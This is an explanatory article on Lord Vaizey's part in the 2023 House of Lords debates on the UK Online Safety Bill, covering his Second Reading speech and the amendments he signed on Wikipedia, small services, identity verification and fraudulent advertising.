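# Lord Vaizey in the House of Lords debates on the Online Safety Bill, 2023

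## The Online Safety Bill and Vaizey's part in the debates

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a United Kingdom law that requires websites, apps and search engines to protect users from illegal content, and children from some legal content as well. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act was called the Online Safety Bill until it received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, debated it from February to September of that year. Ed Vaizey, who sits there as Lord Vaizey of Didcot, was among the Conservative peers who took part. He had handled digital policy as a minister until 2016, and he wanted Parliament to pass the Bill quickly. He asked only one question about the Bill before it reached the Lords, and spoke on only three days after that.

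### What the Bill did

The government set out its plan in a White Paper in April 2019 and published a draft Bill in May 2021. Ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 17 March 2022, and it reached the Lords on 18 January 2023. The *Online Safety Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023), which the sponsoring Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and Home Office wrote for Parliament, are the fullest plain account of the Bill at that point. Most of the services it covered had until then faced no British regulation of user safety. Ofcom did regulate video-sharing platforms, and could fine a company £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever was greater.

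The Bill covered search engines, sites that publish their own pornography, and "user-to-user services", meaning any site or app on which users can come across what other users have posted. This last category included sites of any size, however little of their content came from users. A service fell within the Bill if it had a significant number of users in the UK, if it targeted the UK market, or if people in the UK could use it and it posed a material risk of significant harm to them. Email, text messages and one-to-one voice calls were exempt. Sites where users could only comment on or review the publisher's own material were also exempt, and this covered newspaper comment pages. Wikipedia did not qualify for this exemption because its users write the articles.

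Every user-to-user and search service had to assess the risk that its users would encounter illegal content, and then take proportionate steps against it. The strictest duties concerned "priority" offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, revenge pornography and encouraging suicide. User-to-user services had to design their systems to prevent people from encountering such material and to minimise the time it stayed up. They had to take down other illegal content swiftly once they knew about it. What counted as proportionate depended on the risks a service had found and on its size and capacity, so a hobby forum had to do less than Facebook. It still had to do the assessment, though, and the burden of that work on small sites prompted the amendment that Vaizey spoke for in April.

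Services that children were likely to use had to carry out a second assessment, which covered functionality, or how a service works, including recommendation algorithms and features that feed a user one item after another. The Bill sorted legal content that was harmful to children into grades. Services had to keep "primary priority" content from children of every age, for which the departments suggested age verification, a check of a user's age against evidence. They had to protect the age groups at risk from "priority" content. Ministers were to specify later, in regulations, what content belonged in each grade. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister who opened the Lords debate printed in Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2023), gave pornography, bullying and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders as examples of what the children's duties would cover.

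A top tier, the Category 1 services, carried further duties. The Secretary of State would set the threshold conditions and Ofcom would decide which services met them; Parkinson described the group as "the largest and most risky platforms". These companies had to do the following, among other things:

- offer adults tools to filter what they saw and optional verification of their identity;
- take account of free expression when they made decisions about journalism and political content, and warn recognised news publishers before removing their material;
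- publish an assessment of how their safety measures affected free expression and privacy;
- guard users against fraudulent advertising.

Ofcom was to set out much of the practical detail in codes of practice. DCMS and the Home Office explained that a company which followed the measures recommended in a code would count as having met the corresponding duty. A company could choose other measures, but it had to keep a written record of how they met the duty. For breaches, Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and could ask a court to block a site or cut off its payment and advertising services. Senior managers could be prosecuted over failures to give Ofcom the information it demanded. The government had also promised an amendment to make them liable if they connived at breaches that risked serious harm to children.

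### The removal of the "legal but harmful" duties

As introduced in March 2022, the Bill had gone further to protect adults. It would have required Category 1 services to address legal content that might harm adults, in categories that ministers would designate by regulation. This was the most disputed part of the Bill, and the government announced on 28 November 2022 that it would remove it.

The UK government's press release *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* gave two reasons. Companies anxious to avoid sanctions might take down legitimate posts, and a future government could use the power to influence what private companies did about lawful speech. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, repeated the case in the Commons on 17 January 2023, the day before the Bill went to the Lords. In her speech, which Parallel Parliament (2023) reprints, she said she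 had shared critics' fear of a "quasi-legal grey area" in which companies would be encouraged to delete what people may lawfully say in the street.

Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation that had followed the Bill closely, disputed this account of the old duties. It called the belief that platforms would have to take down legal content "completely unfounded". That is a fair correction about what the duty required, since platforms can address a category of content without deleting it. But it does not resolve the government's worry about incentives, because a company that risks a fine of a tenth of its revenue for doing too little has some reason to delete content when in doubt. The duties never came into force, so nobody can now say whether companies would have done this.

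In their place the government put what it called the "triple shield". Platforms would have to remove illegal content, as the Bill already required. Category 1 services would have to enforce their own terms of service, and could remove lawful posts or ban users only where those terms allowed it. They would also have to give adults tools to reduce their exposure to lawful content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or that is abusive or incites hatred on grounds such as race, religion, sex or disability. Companies could still set whatever terms they liked, so a platform that chose to permit false but lawful health advice would have no duty under the Bill to act against it for adults. The Bill kept its duties to protect children.

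Ministers appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 25 January. *Online Safety Bill arrives at the House of Lords* (2023), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that members worried vulnerable adults might not know how to switch on the bill's filters for adults, or might be in no state of mind to do so. Paul Scully, the technology minister, replied that turning the filters on by default would stop people from exploring what they wanted to explore. A week later, Vaizey called the government's decision on "legal but harmful" content the right compromise.

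### The stages in the Lords

A bill from the Commons goes through a fixed series of stages in the Lords, and what a peer can achieve varies considerably between them. The dates below come from Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023*.

| Stage | Date in 2023 | What a peer can do |
|---|---|---|
| First Reading | 18 January | Nothing of substance: the House receives the Bill without debate |
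| Second Reading | 1 February | Speak on the Bill as a whole and signal amendments to come |
| Committee | Ten days, 19 April to 22 June | Table or sign amendments to any clause, speak on them, and question the minister |
| Report | Five days, 6 to 19 July | Bring back unresolved amendments and press them to a vote |
| Third Reading | 6 September | Propose final corrections and clarifications |
| Commons amendments | 19 September | Accept the Commons' changes, reject them or offer alternatives |
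| Royal Assent | 26 October | Nothing: the Bill becomes an Act |

The Committee and Report stages matter most for understanding Vaizey's record. UK Parliament's amendment paper, *Online Safety Bill*, shows that the Lords took the Bill in a "Committee of the Whole House", so any peer could join in. Many amendments at this stage are probing amendments, meant to get the minister to explain or reconsider something, and their sponsors usually withdraw them once the minister has answered. A peer's name on such an amendment shows that the peer thought the issue deserved an answer, but it is weaker evidence of support for the exact wording than a vote would be. At Report, peers tend to decide which points to press, and most of the votes that change a bill take place then.

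### Vaizey's career and interests

Vaizey was the Conservative MP for Wantage, in Oxfordshire, from 2005 to 2019. According to his TheyWorkForYou profile, *Lord Vaizey of Didcot*, he became a junior minister for culture in May 2010, was promoted to Minister of State for Culture and the Digital Economy in July 2014, and left office in July 2016. He claims credit on his website for bringing broadband to more than four million rural homes and for the introduction of 4G. He was in office when British ministers began to press internet companies over child abuse images and children's access to pornography, and he drew on his memories of that period in the 2023 debates.

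Vaizey entered the Lords in September 2020 and joined the Communications and Digital Committee the next month. He was still a member when the committee questioned ministers about the Bill, but his membership ended on 31 January 2023, the day before Second Reading, and he spoke in all the later debates as an ordinary backbencher. He does not seem to have chosen to leave. In a debate on 7 July, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2023), he referred to the committee's chair as his former chair, "because I was kicked off the committee". His tone was light, and he gave no reason.

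He had also tried to become chair of Ofcom before he praised it in 2023. In March 2022 he told the Lords that he had had his second interview for the post that week, and invited the minister to tell the House how it had gone. The job went to Lord Grade of Yarmouth, a former television executive. LBC reported that Vaizey had been one of the other candidates.

The outside interest he mentioned most often was Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation that campaigns for children's safety online. His description of the role varied. In the March 2022 debate he said that he chaired its UK branch (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report) Debate*, 2022). That November he called himself an adviser, at Second Reading he spoke of "my work with" it, and in a later debate on a bill of Lord Holmes's he called himself "a paid adviser" (Parallel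 Parliament). These descriptions do not establish whether the work was paid in early 2023, but he did have a declared tie to a campaign group when he spoke on children's safety.

In March 2022 he also declared a seat on the advisory board of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, sat on the same board. Vaizey later signed an amendment on Wikipedia, though nothing he said in the debates links it to their shared membership of the board. A speaker biography, Advertising Week's *Lord Ed Vaizey*, adds a position at LionTree, an investment bank that specialises in media and technology, and advisory work for several smaller technology firms. The biography is undated and does not show which of these posts he held in 2023.

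*Lord Vaizey of Didcot*, a page of official register extracts on the site Consolidate, shows that in 2019, while still an MP, he held NewsGuard share options then worth £19,322 and received £5,000 a month for sitting on a technology and media advisory board at FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm. The page's dated Lords entries run from 2024 to 2026, so they do not establish which technology interests he had registered in 2023. His own declarations in the chamber remain the best evidence for that year.

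### His contributions, by date

Vaizey's first recorded intervention on the Bill in this period came while it was still in the Commons. On 7 November 2022, during questions to the minister, he declared his interest in Common Sense Media and asked whether it was time to "expedite the Bill" and let Ofcom start to regulate, citing Elon Musk's recent takeover of Twitter as a reason for haste. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate* records the exchange. He called the Bill "the end of the beginning, not the beginning of the end", and half of that phrase was used again in February and April. The minister agreed that the Bill was urgent but pointed out that the Commons had to finish first.

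Vaizey also told the House that day that the Bill was "ready to come here". Three weeks later the government announced that it would remove the "legal but harmful" duties for adults, and in December the Commons sent parts of the Bill back to committee to be rewritten. So he was as willing to take the Bill with those duties as without them.

His record on the Bill from then on is as follows.

- 7 November 2022: the question urging the government to speed up the Bill.
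- 1 February 2023, Second Reading: a speech in support of the Bill, of Ofcom as regulator, and of other peers' plans for stronger age verification.
- 25 April 2023, second day of Committee: a speech for Amendment 9, which he had signed and which he called in effect "the Wikipedia amendment".
- 2 May 2023, fourth day of Committee: a one-line interruption of Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a fellow Conservative, and a brief speech backing a group of amendments on children's safety.

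Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate*, an index of Vaizey's speeches that dates from after Royal Assent, lists none after 2 May, whether at Report, at Third Reading or on the Commons amendments. The gap is probably real, since the equivalent page for one of his colleagues, Parallel Parliament's *All 17 Lord Moylan contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*, lists the Report days and 6 September. Vaizey was still attending the House, and spoke at length about the creative industries on 7 July, the day after Report began. The index covers only speeches, so it does not show how he voted.

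This version of the debates also runs neighbouring speeches together under Vaizey's name. Its layout makes a long argument for binding codes of practice look like his, but the speaker was Baroness Harding, who mentions being "the mother of two teenage girls". In the version that names each speaker, Vaizey has only one sentence before his own short speech that day. Harding had been reading out a list of more than a dozen amendments, and he suggested that she "may have left one out".

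## The Second Reading speech: why regulate, and why through Ofcom

Vaizey spoke for about five minutes on 1 February 2023, early in a debate that had 66 speakers and ran past ten at night. The text in Parallel Parliament shows that he discussed no individual clause of the Bill. He spent much of the speech recalling two earlier attempts to deal with harm on the internet, which largely shaped the view of regulation he then defended.

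### Two precedents

His first precedent was copyright. A dozen years earlier, he said, infringement had been "the big issue of the day" online. He said that technology, licensing and new businesses such as the music service Spotify had together made a difference, although piracy had never gone away and never would. He gave no figures. His list of remedies included no statute or regulator, which makes copyright an odd precedent for a bill of more than 200 clauses. It works better as a warning against expecting a complete solution, since piracy became more manageable but was never solved.

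The second precedent involved a threat of legislation. Vaizey traced the Bill back to a short Commons debate that Claire Perry, then the MP for Devizes, had opened on protecting children from adult content. David Cameron, then Prime Minister, asked her to carry out a review. Vaizey said Cameron's "biggest intervention", however, was to confront Google over child sexual abuse. Most people at the time thought politicians did not understand technology and should leave it alone. Cameron told Google that he would legislate unless it acted. Google had said this was impossible, Vaizey recalled, but it eventually produced "something like 150,000 search terms" that would return no results and refer the searcher to help.

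Reports from 2013 support the outline of this story. In *The internet and pornography*, a speech given on 22 July, Cameron (2013) called for action on what children could find online. He asked search companies whether they would stop returning results for a blacklist of terms supplied by the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, a police body, and gave them until October to answer. He said ministers were already looking at legislation in case progress was "slow or non-existent", according to Pinsent Masons' *ISPs agree to activate pornography filters by default in Ofcom-overseen scheme*.

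The companies announced their changes on 18 November, the day of a summit at Downing Street. In the government's news story, *PM hosts internet safety summit*, Cameron recalled that Google and Microsoft had said in July that blocking results "couldn't be done, that it shouldn't be done". This matches Vaizey's memory, though it is Cameron's version of what the companies said.

Vaizey's figure of 150,000 does not match sources from the time. Hui (2013), in *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results (Update)*, reported Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, as saying that the company had cleaned up the results for over 100,000 search terms. The summit's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street communique* also gives 100,000. Channel 4's *Google and Bing pledge to block online child abuse images* (2013) mentions a further 13,000 terms that would bring up warnings and point people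 towards help, for a total of only 113,000. Schmidt also said that day that Google would introduce the changes in 150 languages, so Vaizey may have mixed up the two figures after nine years. The list may also have grown later.

He also left out Microsoft, which described making similar changes to its Bing search engine with support from the police centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that finds and removes child abuse images (Microsoft, 2013).

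These slips do not damage his argument much. The bigger problem is that the Google case was unusually well suited to government pressure. The material was illegal, the police could list search terms with only one plausible purpose, and the two companies covered 95% of the market. Even then, Channel 4 reported that experts expected the effect to be minimal, and the companies still had to work on a plan for peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. Lord Frost, a Conservative peer, said the Online Safety Bill covered 25,000 companies, which is too many for a prime minister to invite to Downing Street, and much of the dispute about the Bill concerned lawful speech.

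### "Many governors"

Vaizey concluded from this history that the internet "has always had many governors". He meant charities and other civil society groups, businesses and the platforms, all of which would have to keep policing it after the Bill passed. The Google episode supports this. Cameron made the threat, the police supplied the list, and the Internet Watch Foundation did much of the continuing work. The government announced at the summit that the foundation would receive another £1.5 million, would roughly triple its team of analysts and would begin searching proactively for abuse sites.

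He also insisted that platforms "are not publishers or broadcasters; they are still new technology". A newspaper is responsible for each article it prints, and a law that treated Facebook the same way would make it responsible for each post. Vaizey wanted the law to focus instead on how platforms ran their services.

Lord Austin of Dudley, a non-affiliated peer, took the opposite view. He said Twitter and its rivals were "clearly publishers", already chose what people saw, and should answer for their material as newspapers do. Vaizey's only stated reason for treating them differently was that they were new, which was getting harder to argue. Baroness Harding told the House that Facebook had launched in the UK the year her second daughter was born, and that her daughter was now 15.

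Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who chairs the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, argued that companies engineer everything about their services, including the algorithms that hold people's attention. Parliament should therefore demand product safety from them, she said, as it would from any other industry. This seems a better basis for the Bill than either of the other positions, because it explains why a company should assess and reduce risks without anyone first having to decide whether Facebook resembles a newspaper.

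### Why Ofcom

Vaizey said he supported the Bill "unequivocally", and "in whatever form it takes" once the Lords had considered it. His reason was that it was time to regulate the internet. In the same speech he promised to back amendments from Lord Bethell and Baroness Kidron, but his support did not depend on them.

Vaizey said Ofcom was "absolutely the right regulator" and that its preparations had hugely impressed him. He did not compare it with any alternative. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat with 25 years' experience of internet regulation, made a fuller case for leaving the decisions to Ofcom. He said regulating traditional media was like directing the few thousand flights that cross the UK each day, while regulating social media was like trying to control 30 million private cars. Any system that removes bad posts will also remove some good ones, so somebody has to decide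 how many good posts can be wrongly removed and how many bad ones missed. Allan wanted Ofcom to decide this without ministers or campaigners second-guessing it.

Many peers worried that Ofcom would not be free to do this, because Clause 39 allowed the Secretary of State to direct it to change its codes of practice. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, warned that a minister could in theory keep sending a draft back indefinitely before Parliament saw it. Harding thought the clause would tempt ministers to trade children's safety against economic growth. Lord Parkinson, the minister, offered to limit the power to exceptional circumstances and a defined list of reasons, but defended keeping it on the grounds that the government has information a regulator lacks, for instance on national security. Stowell had already called the proposed change inadequate.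 Vaizey's speech did not mention the power, which is a gap in an argument that relied so heavily on Ofcom.

Lord Moylan, another Conservative, objected to giving the job to a regulator at all and said Ofcom would be "wholly unaccountable". He would have welcomed a short bill making it a crime to show children specified harmful material. Such a bill would be clearer, but it would cover only the material Parliament specified, whereas several speakers had described harm from the way algorithms repeated and amplified posts.

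### Policing the terms and conditions

Vaizey said the Bill's overall approach was right because it would police "not every piece of content but the terms and conditions". This describes only part of the Bill, since the duties on illegal material and the protection of children applied whatever a platform's terms said. It fits the part of the "triple shield" that made Category 1 companies keep to their own terms on lawful posts, without requiring ministers or Ofcom to rule on individual ones. Parkinson expected this duty to make a practical difference, because Meta, Twitter and TikTok all said they banned abuse and harassment, but both were easy to find on their sites.

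Kidron feared "a race to the bottom" if companies were "author, judge and jury" of their own terms. Baroness D'Souza, a crossbencher concerned mainly with free expression, pointed out that they could also change those terms at will. Baroness Fox of Buckley, a non-affiliated peer, thought companies would use their terms to censor lawful speech in the name of safety. Kidron and Fox wanted very different things from the Bill, but they had found the same weakness in it, which was that Ofcom would have little say over those terms.

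To judge whether a company follows its rules, outsiders need to know what it does with the posts it receives. Vaizey said that Ofcom had that week published "a very important document" showing that transparency would make "a massive difference". He did not name the document, but the best match is an article by three members of Ofcom's online safety team, which Ofcom published the day before he spoke. *Looking ahead to online regulation* (Harling, Henesy and Simmance, 2023) argues that platforms' voluntary reports give only a partial account of what happens inside them. Under the Bill, Ofcom would tell certain platforms what to publish and in what form, and would publish its own report each year.

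The article shows why the choice of figures matters. If a platform removes 140,000 pieces of hate speech in one quarter and more in the next, its users may have posted more of it, its detection may have improved, or it may have widened its definition of hate speech. *Transparency Reporting*, the longer paper by Harling, Henesy and Simmance on which the article is based, adds that averages can hide a small group, such as the 5% of users under 18 who come across an overwhelming amount of suicide content.

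They call transparency a "major tool" for changing companies' behaviour, but acknowledge that there is little evidence from online services. Their evidence comes from other fields, including research suggesting that American water suppliers broke safety rules less often once they had to disclose violations. Vaizey's "massive difference" was therefore a prediction. The power became law. Under section 77 of the Act, a platform in one of the regulated categories that receives a notice from Ofcom must publish a report that is complete and accurate in all material respects.

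### The compromise on "legal but harmful"

In his next sentence Vaizey said that the government had "made the right compromise on legal but harmful", meaning its decision to drop the duties on lawful content that might harm adults. He did not explain why. Judging by the rest of the speech, the likeliest reasons are that the change kept the approach through terms and conditions, which he had just praised, and removed a dispute that might have delayed a bill he wanted passed quickly. He had been ready to accept the Bill with the old duties in it, so he probably did not feel strongly about them.

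His two sentences are hard to reconcile, however. Enders Analysis (2023), in *Online Safety Bill*, a research note published that January, judged the retreat sensible but said it reduced transparency. Category 1 companies would no longer have to assess the risks their services posed to adults. Stowell told the House that her committee wanted those assessments restored. She argued that they would help both critics and supporters of the old duties, since companies would have to be open about how they balanced safety against free speech. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Vaizey among the members present when the committee questioned ministers a week earlier, but he did not take up the request in his speech.

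Several crossbenchers thought that the compromise had left adults exposed:

- Baroness Campbell of Surbiton, speaking about the abuse of disabled people, wanted the old provisions restored "at the very least".
- Baroness Hollins said that the Bill now assumed all adults had the capacity to protect themselves all of the time, which was untrue of some people with learning disabilities or mental illness.
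- Baroness Bull returned to the worry, which committee members had raised in January, about filters that were off by default. Having them on would cause other adults no hardship, she argued, since they could easily turn them off.

Baroness Parminter, a Liberal Democrat whose adult daughter has anorexia, asked how she could get her daughter to opt out of harmful content when she could not get her to eat.

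Peers who worried about free speech mostly welcomed the retreat from the "legal but harmful" provisions, but some thought the remaining duties would still lead companies to remove too much. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, the Labour peer who ran Index on Censorship, described a video of a protest in Lebanon that platforms had deleted because an algorithm picked up the word "Hezbollah", although the crowd was chanting against Hezbollah. She was concerned about the duties on illegal content, which nobody in the debate proposed to abandon, so restoring or removing the "legal but harmful" provisions would not have solved the problem.

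Parkinson replied that adults had lost no protection, because the duty to enforce terms covered all of a platform's rules, not only those about harms on a ministerial list. The largest platforms already prohibited the most abusive material, he said, and vulnerable adults would have the filters and easier ways to complain. This answer is reasonable only as long as platforms keep strict terms, and Baroness Merron, for Labour, had already cited the takeover of Twitter as a sign of how quickly a platform can change. Parkinson also did not answer Bull's point about default settings. On the evidence of this debate, the compromise was easier to defend as a way of limiting government influence over lawful speech than as protection for vulnerable adults.

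### "The end of the beginning"

Vaizey finished by calling the Bill "the end of the beginning", a phrase of Churchill's that he had already used in November. He said platforms would be accountable for the first time, though the Bill would not remove everything nasty from the internet. Stowell agreed later that evening that the Bill was the start of online regulation.

He used the phrase again in Committee on 25 April, in a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament. He expected Ofcom to have its own priorities and to choose whom to hold to account. He said many of its powers would depend on its relationships with platforms as well as on the legislation. He had hosted lunches in the Lords at which Google talked to peers about its dealings with Ofcom, he said, but he was not suggesting the relationship was cosy.

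This is close to the lesson Vaizey had taken from Cameron and Google, except that Ofcom now talks to the companies and already has the law to back it. The approach works best with companies that are willing to talk. A week later Harding quoted Ofcom's assessment of the first year of its rules for video-sharing sites, which found "a large variation in platforms' readiness to engage".

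## Amendments to spare Wikipedia and small services

Lord Moylan tabled Amendment 9 to remove Wikipedia and small and micro-businesses from the Bill. Vaizey co-signed it and spoke for it on 25 April 2023. The government estimated that the Bill covered between 20,000 and 25,000 businesses, about four-fifths of them small or micro-businesses. Most businesses covered by the Bill, unlike Google, had nobody who could explain their position to peers over lunch. Wikipedia relies on its users to moderate what other users write.

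### The two exemptions

Amendment 9 would have added two entries to the Bill's schedule of exempt services. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments*, the running order for Committee, gives the full text and lists Moylan as the amendment's only signatory at that point.

The first entry exempted any user-to-user or search service that existed for the "indexing, manipulation, discussion and making available of content in the public interest". Its examples included educational, encyclopaedic, journalistic and statistical content. It had no size limit, so it could cover Wikipedia, but it also had no risk test and did not specify who would decide what was in the public interest. A forum devoted to false stories about vaccines could have claimed the exemption on the grounds that it was discussing journalism.

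The second entry would have exempted any service whose provider was a small or micro-business, as an Act of 2015 defines them. Moylan told the House that it covered "small and medium-sized enterprises", but the wording did not include medium-sized ones. The exemption depended only on the size of the business, so a firm with few staff and a modest turnover could have run a site with millions of users and stayed exempt. On the government's figures, it would have exempted as many as 20,000 businesses. Moylan said the government thought only 120 of them were high risk, and only because they offered features such as livestreaming, which might be innocent.

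Exempt services would not have had the Bill's duties to look for risks in advance and act on them, but they would still have had to obey the general law on matters such as defamation, terrorism and data protection.

Baroness Fox of Buckley's rival scheme, in the same group of amendments, would have exempted services with fewer than a million monthly UK users, but Ofcom could have brought a dangerous one back in after at least 30 days' warning. Amendment 9 was the weaker draft because it had no such safeguard.

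### Why Wikipedia feared the Bill

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and nobody checks an edit before it appears. According to UK Parliament's record of the debate, Fox argued that the duty to "prevent" people from encountering the worst illegal material would require Wikipedia to scan millions of edits in 250 languages for anything illegal under British law, then block material against the wishes of its volunteers.

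This was a strict reading, since the accompanying duty to minimise how long such material stayed up implies that some of it would get through. But a charity's lawyers would have to advise on the word "prevent" with the Bill's fines in mind, so it was reasonable to ask for clearer wording.

Lord Allan of Hallam thought it odd that the Bill covered Wikipedia but not *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He doubted any peer wanted Ofcom to spend its limited resources on Wikipedia. He was also uneasy about a government telling its regulator how to manage a neutral source of information, as some other governments try to do. If the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the site, decided it could not comply, it would have to leave the UK, and British children would lose an encyclopaedia.

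Many Wikipedia editors work anonymously, which gave them a separate reason to worry about any rule requiring people to prove their identity. Fox asked peers to imagine being an editor from Russia.

### Vaizey's speech of 25 April

Vaizey, who had co-signed the amendments, called them only "worthy of debate". Moylan had described the House as split between peers who were passionate about child safety and peers who worried about the Bill's effects on adults and businesses. Vaizey was not sure he agreed, since everybody cared about child safety. He was concerned about the "huge regulatory burden" the Bill might create and the harm it could accidentally do to sites that everyone used.

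He gave no figures for the burden and relied on Fox, who he thought had vividly described what running a small website under the Bill would be like. She had reviewed the government's impact assessment, which put the cost to business at £2.5 billion over ten years. It assumed staff would need 30 minutes to learn the rules and 90 minutes to revise their terms and conditions, and legal advice would cost £39.23 an hour. Fox offered no estimate of her own, but two hours is too little for a bill that even Baroness Kidron, who had served on the committee that examined the draft, called complicated.

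Vaizey said he had signed few amendments because the Bill was turning into a Christmas tree, on which everyone hung their own concern. He had given the same warning at Second Reading, but then promised to support two other peers' amendments. In April he made another exception for Kidron's proposal to give coroners access to data, which he welcomed as "micro-tweaking". His name eventually appeared on at least ten amendments. That is not many when the numbering ran past 300, but some would have made large changes, and two would have added new duties.

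Lord Vaizey presented his "Wikipedia amendment" as a way to balance Ofcom's powers against the burden on sites that everyone agreed were low risk. This argument gave little support to the second exemption, for small businesses, because nobody had agreed that all of them were low risk. Several peers went on to dispute this.

He ended by leaving much to Ofcom, whose task he called "the language of priorities", a phrase associated with the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan. The Google lunches, his example of a working relationship with a platform, do not help the sites that Amendment 9 was meant for, because Google was never going to qualify for either exemption and its experience shows little about how Ofcom would treat a volunteer encyclopaedia or a firm of six people.

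Before Vaizey spoke, Moylan had told the minister that it "would not be good enough" to say Ofcom would deal with everything, because Parliament was making the law and should know how it would work. Vaizey, his co-signatory, then came close to giving that answer. Moylan had the stronger argument, at least on costs. If Ofcom leaves a small forum alone, the forum is less likely to be fined, but the law still requires its owner to carry out the risk assessments.

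Lord Strathcarron, an author and publisher who spoke just before Vaizey, said that AI had been the main talking point at the London Book Fair the week before, and that the public-interest exemption would help to future-proof the Bill. Copies of the debate that run speeches together can also make his remark about AI look like Vaizey's.

### The replies

Kidron responded to the small-business exemption by saying that "small is not safe". Her example was a group of incels, men who form an online subculture around resentment of women. It had only 4,000 active users, but it also posted heavily on YouTube, where she put the number of users in the millions. Parallel Parliament's *60 Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* shows that she was much more sympathetic to Wikipedia, to which she had given money. She said it does not entice people in and then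 follow them for six months after they look something up. She asked the minister whether its risk profile was therefore far lower than that of a tiny service that "gets hold of you and keeps on going". Later that day she said such differences should be recognised through Ofcom's risk profiles rather than by removing services from the Bill.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe took a position between Vaizey's and Kidron's. She sympathised with small firms, but said small technology companies become big extremely quickly, and their founders should think about risk before they have a million users a month. She said TikTok had not existed when Parliament began debating the Bill. Her dates were wrong, since TikTok was available in Britain before the White Paper of April 2019, but it had grown fast. She wanted even small firms to carry out a risk assessment "fit for their size". Two days later she compared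 a technology company to a skyscraper, whose foundations are almost impossible to correct once the building is up.

Fox replied that growth was a success story, and that small firms would never become large if the rules crushed them first. This is a fair objection to a heavy assessment, but a weaker one to the light assessment Harding proposed, which would place little burden on a harmless site and might catch a dangerous design early. Harding's argument does not apply to Wikipedia, however, because it was already very large and peers on all sides trusted its design.

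Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, for the government, rejected both exemptions. He said many small services host illegal content and threaten children, so exempting them would undermine the Bill. On the public-interest exemption, he said it would not be feasible to identify providers "working to benefit the public". Those words came from the amendment's explanatory note, but his objection also applies to the operative text, which referred to "content in the public interest", a phrase no easier to define.

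Parkinson gave reassurances that low-risk services would have minimal duties, that ministers could exempt further types of service by regulation, and that sites which already moderated effectively through their communities, "such as Wikipedia", could carry on. Moylan interrupted to ask how Ofcom would keep up with 25,000 risk assessments. Parkinson answered that Ofcom had recruited and prepared for the work, and suggested that Moylan attend its briefings. He made the government's intentions for Wikipedia clear but offered no wording in the Bill that it could rely on.

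### Illegal content: Amendments 17 and 18

The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* shows Vaizey's name under Moylan's on several more amendments, including Amendment 26, on age checks. Amendments 17 and 18, which Fox also signed, addressed the core of the duty on illegal content.

Amendment 17 would have replaced the duty to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content with a duty to protect them from harm arising from it. Amendment 18 would have deleted the duty to minimise how long such content stayed up. A service would have had to take illegal content down swiftly, but only once someone alerted it "to the presence of that content and its illegality" or it found out in some other way. According to the explanatory note, the aim was to avoid monitoring, prior restraint and denial of access.

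This would have benefited both freedom of expression and privacy. A company that need not look for illegal posts has less reason to scan what everyone writes, or to delete lawful posts that resemble illegal ones. Moylan defended the same approach on 27 April in a debate on small search engines, recorded by Parallel Parliament. He argued that constant monitoring could ruin a small business and that removing harmful material soon after it appeared should sometimes be enough. Harding replied that she was more concerned about harm that builds up through a service's design, which deleting items one at a time cannot fix.

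The two amendments would have greatly weakened enforcement. Somebody has to see an image of child abuse before they can report it, and people who share such images in a closed group will not report them. The amendments would also have applied to Facebook as much as to Wikipedia. They fit badly with Vaizey's account of how David Cameron pressed Google to block searches for abuse images in advance. Vaizey never explained in the chamber why he had signed them. A narrower change, limited to sites with effective community moderation, would have addressed Wikipedia's problem with much less risk.

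### Identity checks: Amendments 38, 39, 139 and 140

Category 1 services had to let adults filter out users who had not verified their identity. On Twitter, this would let someone stop receiving abuse from anonymous accounts, but several people may write a single sentence on Wikipedia, and only some of them may have verified their identity.

Amendments 38 and 39 would have deleted these requirements. According to their explanatory note, Moylan and Vaizey wanted to avoid making sites display, on demand, only the parts of a paragraph or sentence that verified users wrote. Sites would also have to stop other users from amending those parts. In the worst case, a verified vandal could insert a false claim and prevent anonymous volunteers from correcting it.

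This is the best argument behind any of the amendments Vaizey signed, because the feature would damage the process that keeps Wikipedia reliable. It would also put pressure on editors to give up their anonymity, even though verification was optional. But the amendments would have removed the filter from every Category 1 service, including those where people most wanted it. By contrast, an amendment from Labour's Lord Stevenson of Balmacara would have let users see whether another user was verified. Vaizey also signed two other amendments on identity verification, 139 and 140.

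### Fraudulent advertisements: Amendments 94 and 95

The two amendments that Vaizey signed with Lord Lucas would have added to platforms' duties. The Bill already required the largest social media and search companies to act against fraudulent advertising. Amendment 94, for Category 1 services, and Amendment 95, for search engines, would have also required them to give a "specified authority" information about each fraudulent advertisement and the person who had tried to place it.

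The purpose was to let the authorities analyse the flow of such advertisements and act against the people behind them. This seems sensible, because if a platform only removes an advertisement, the fraudster can take it to another site, and nobody has a full record of the activity. However, the drafting was loose and did not specify which authority would receive the data or what the data would include. It also offered no protection to an honest advertiser whom a platform had wrongly reported. The proposal was the kind of addition Vaizey had complained about, though only large companies would have had to pay for it.

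### What became of the amendments

None of these changes became law. The Act contains neither of the exemptions in Amendment 9. It kept the filter for unverified users and the duty to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. Its sections on fraudulent advertising do not require the flow of data that Lucas and Vaizey proposed.

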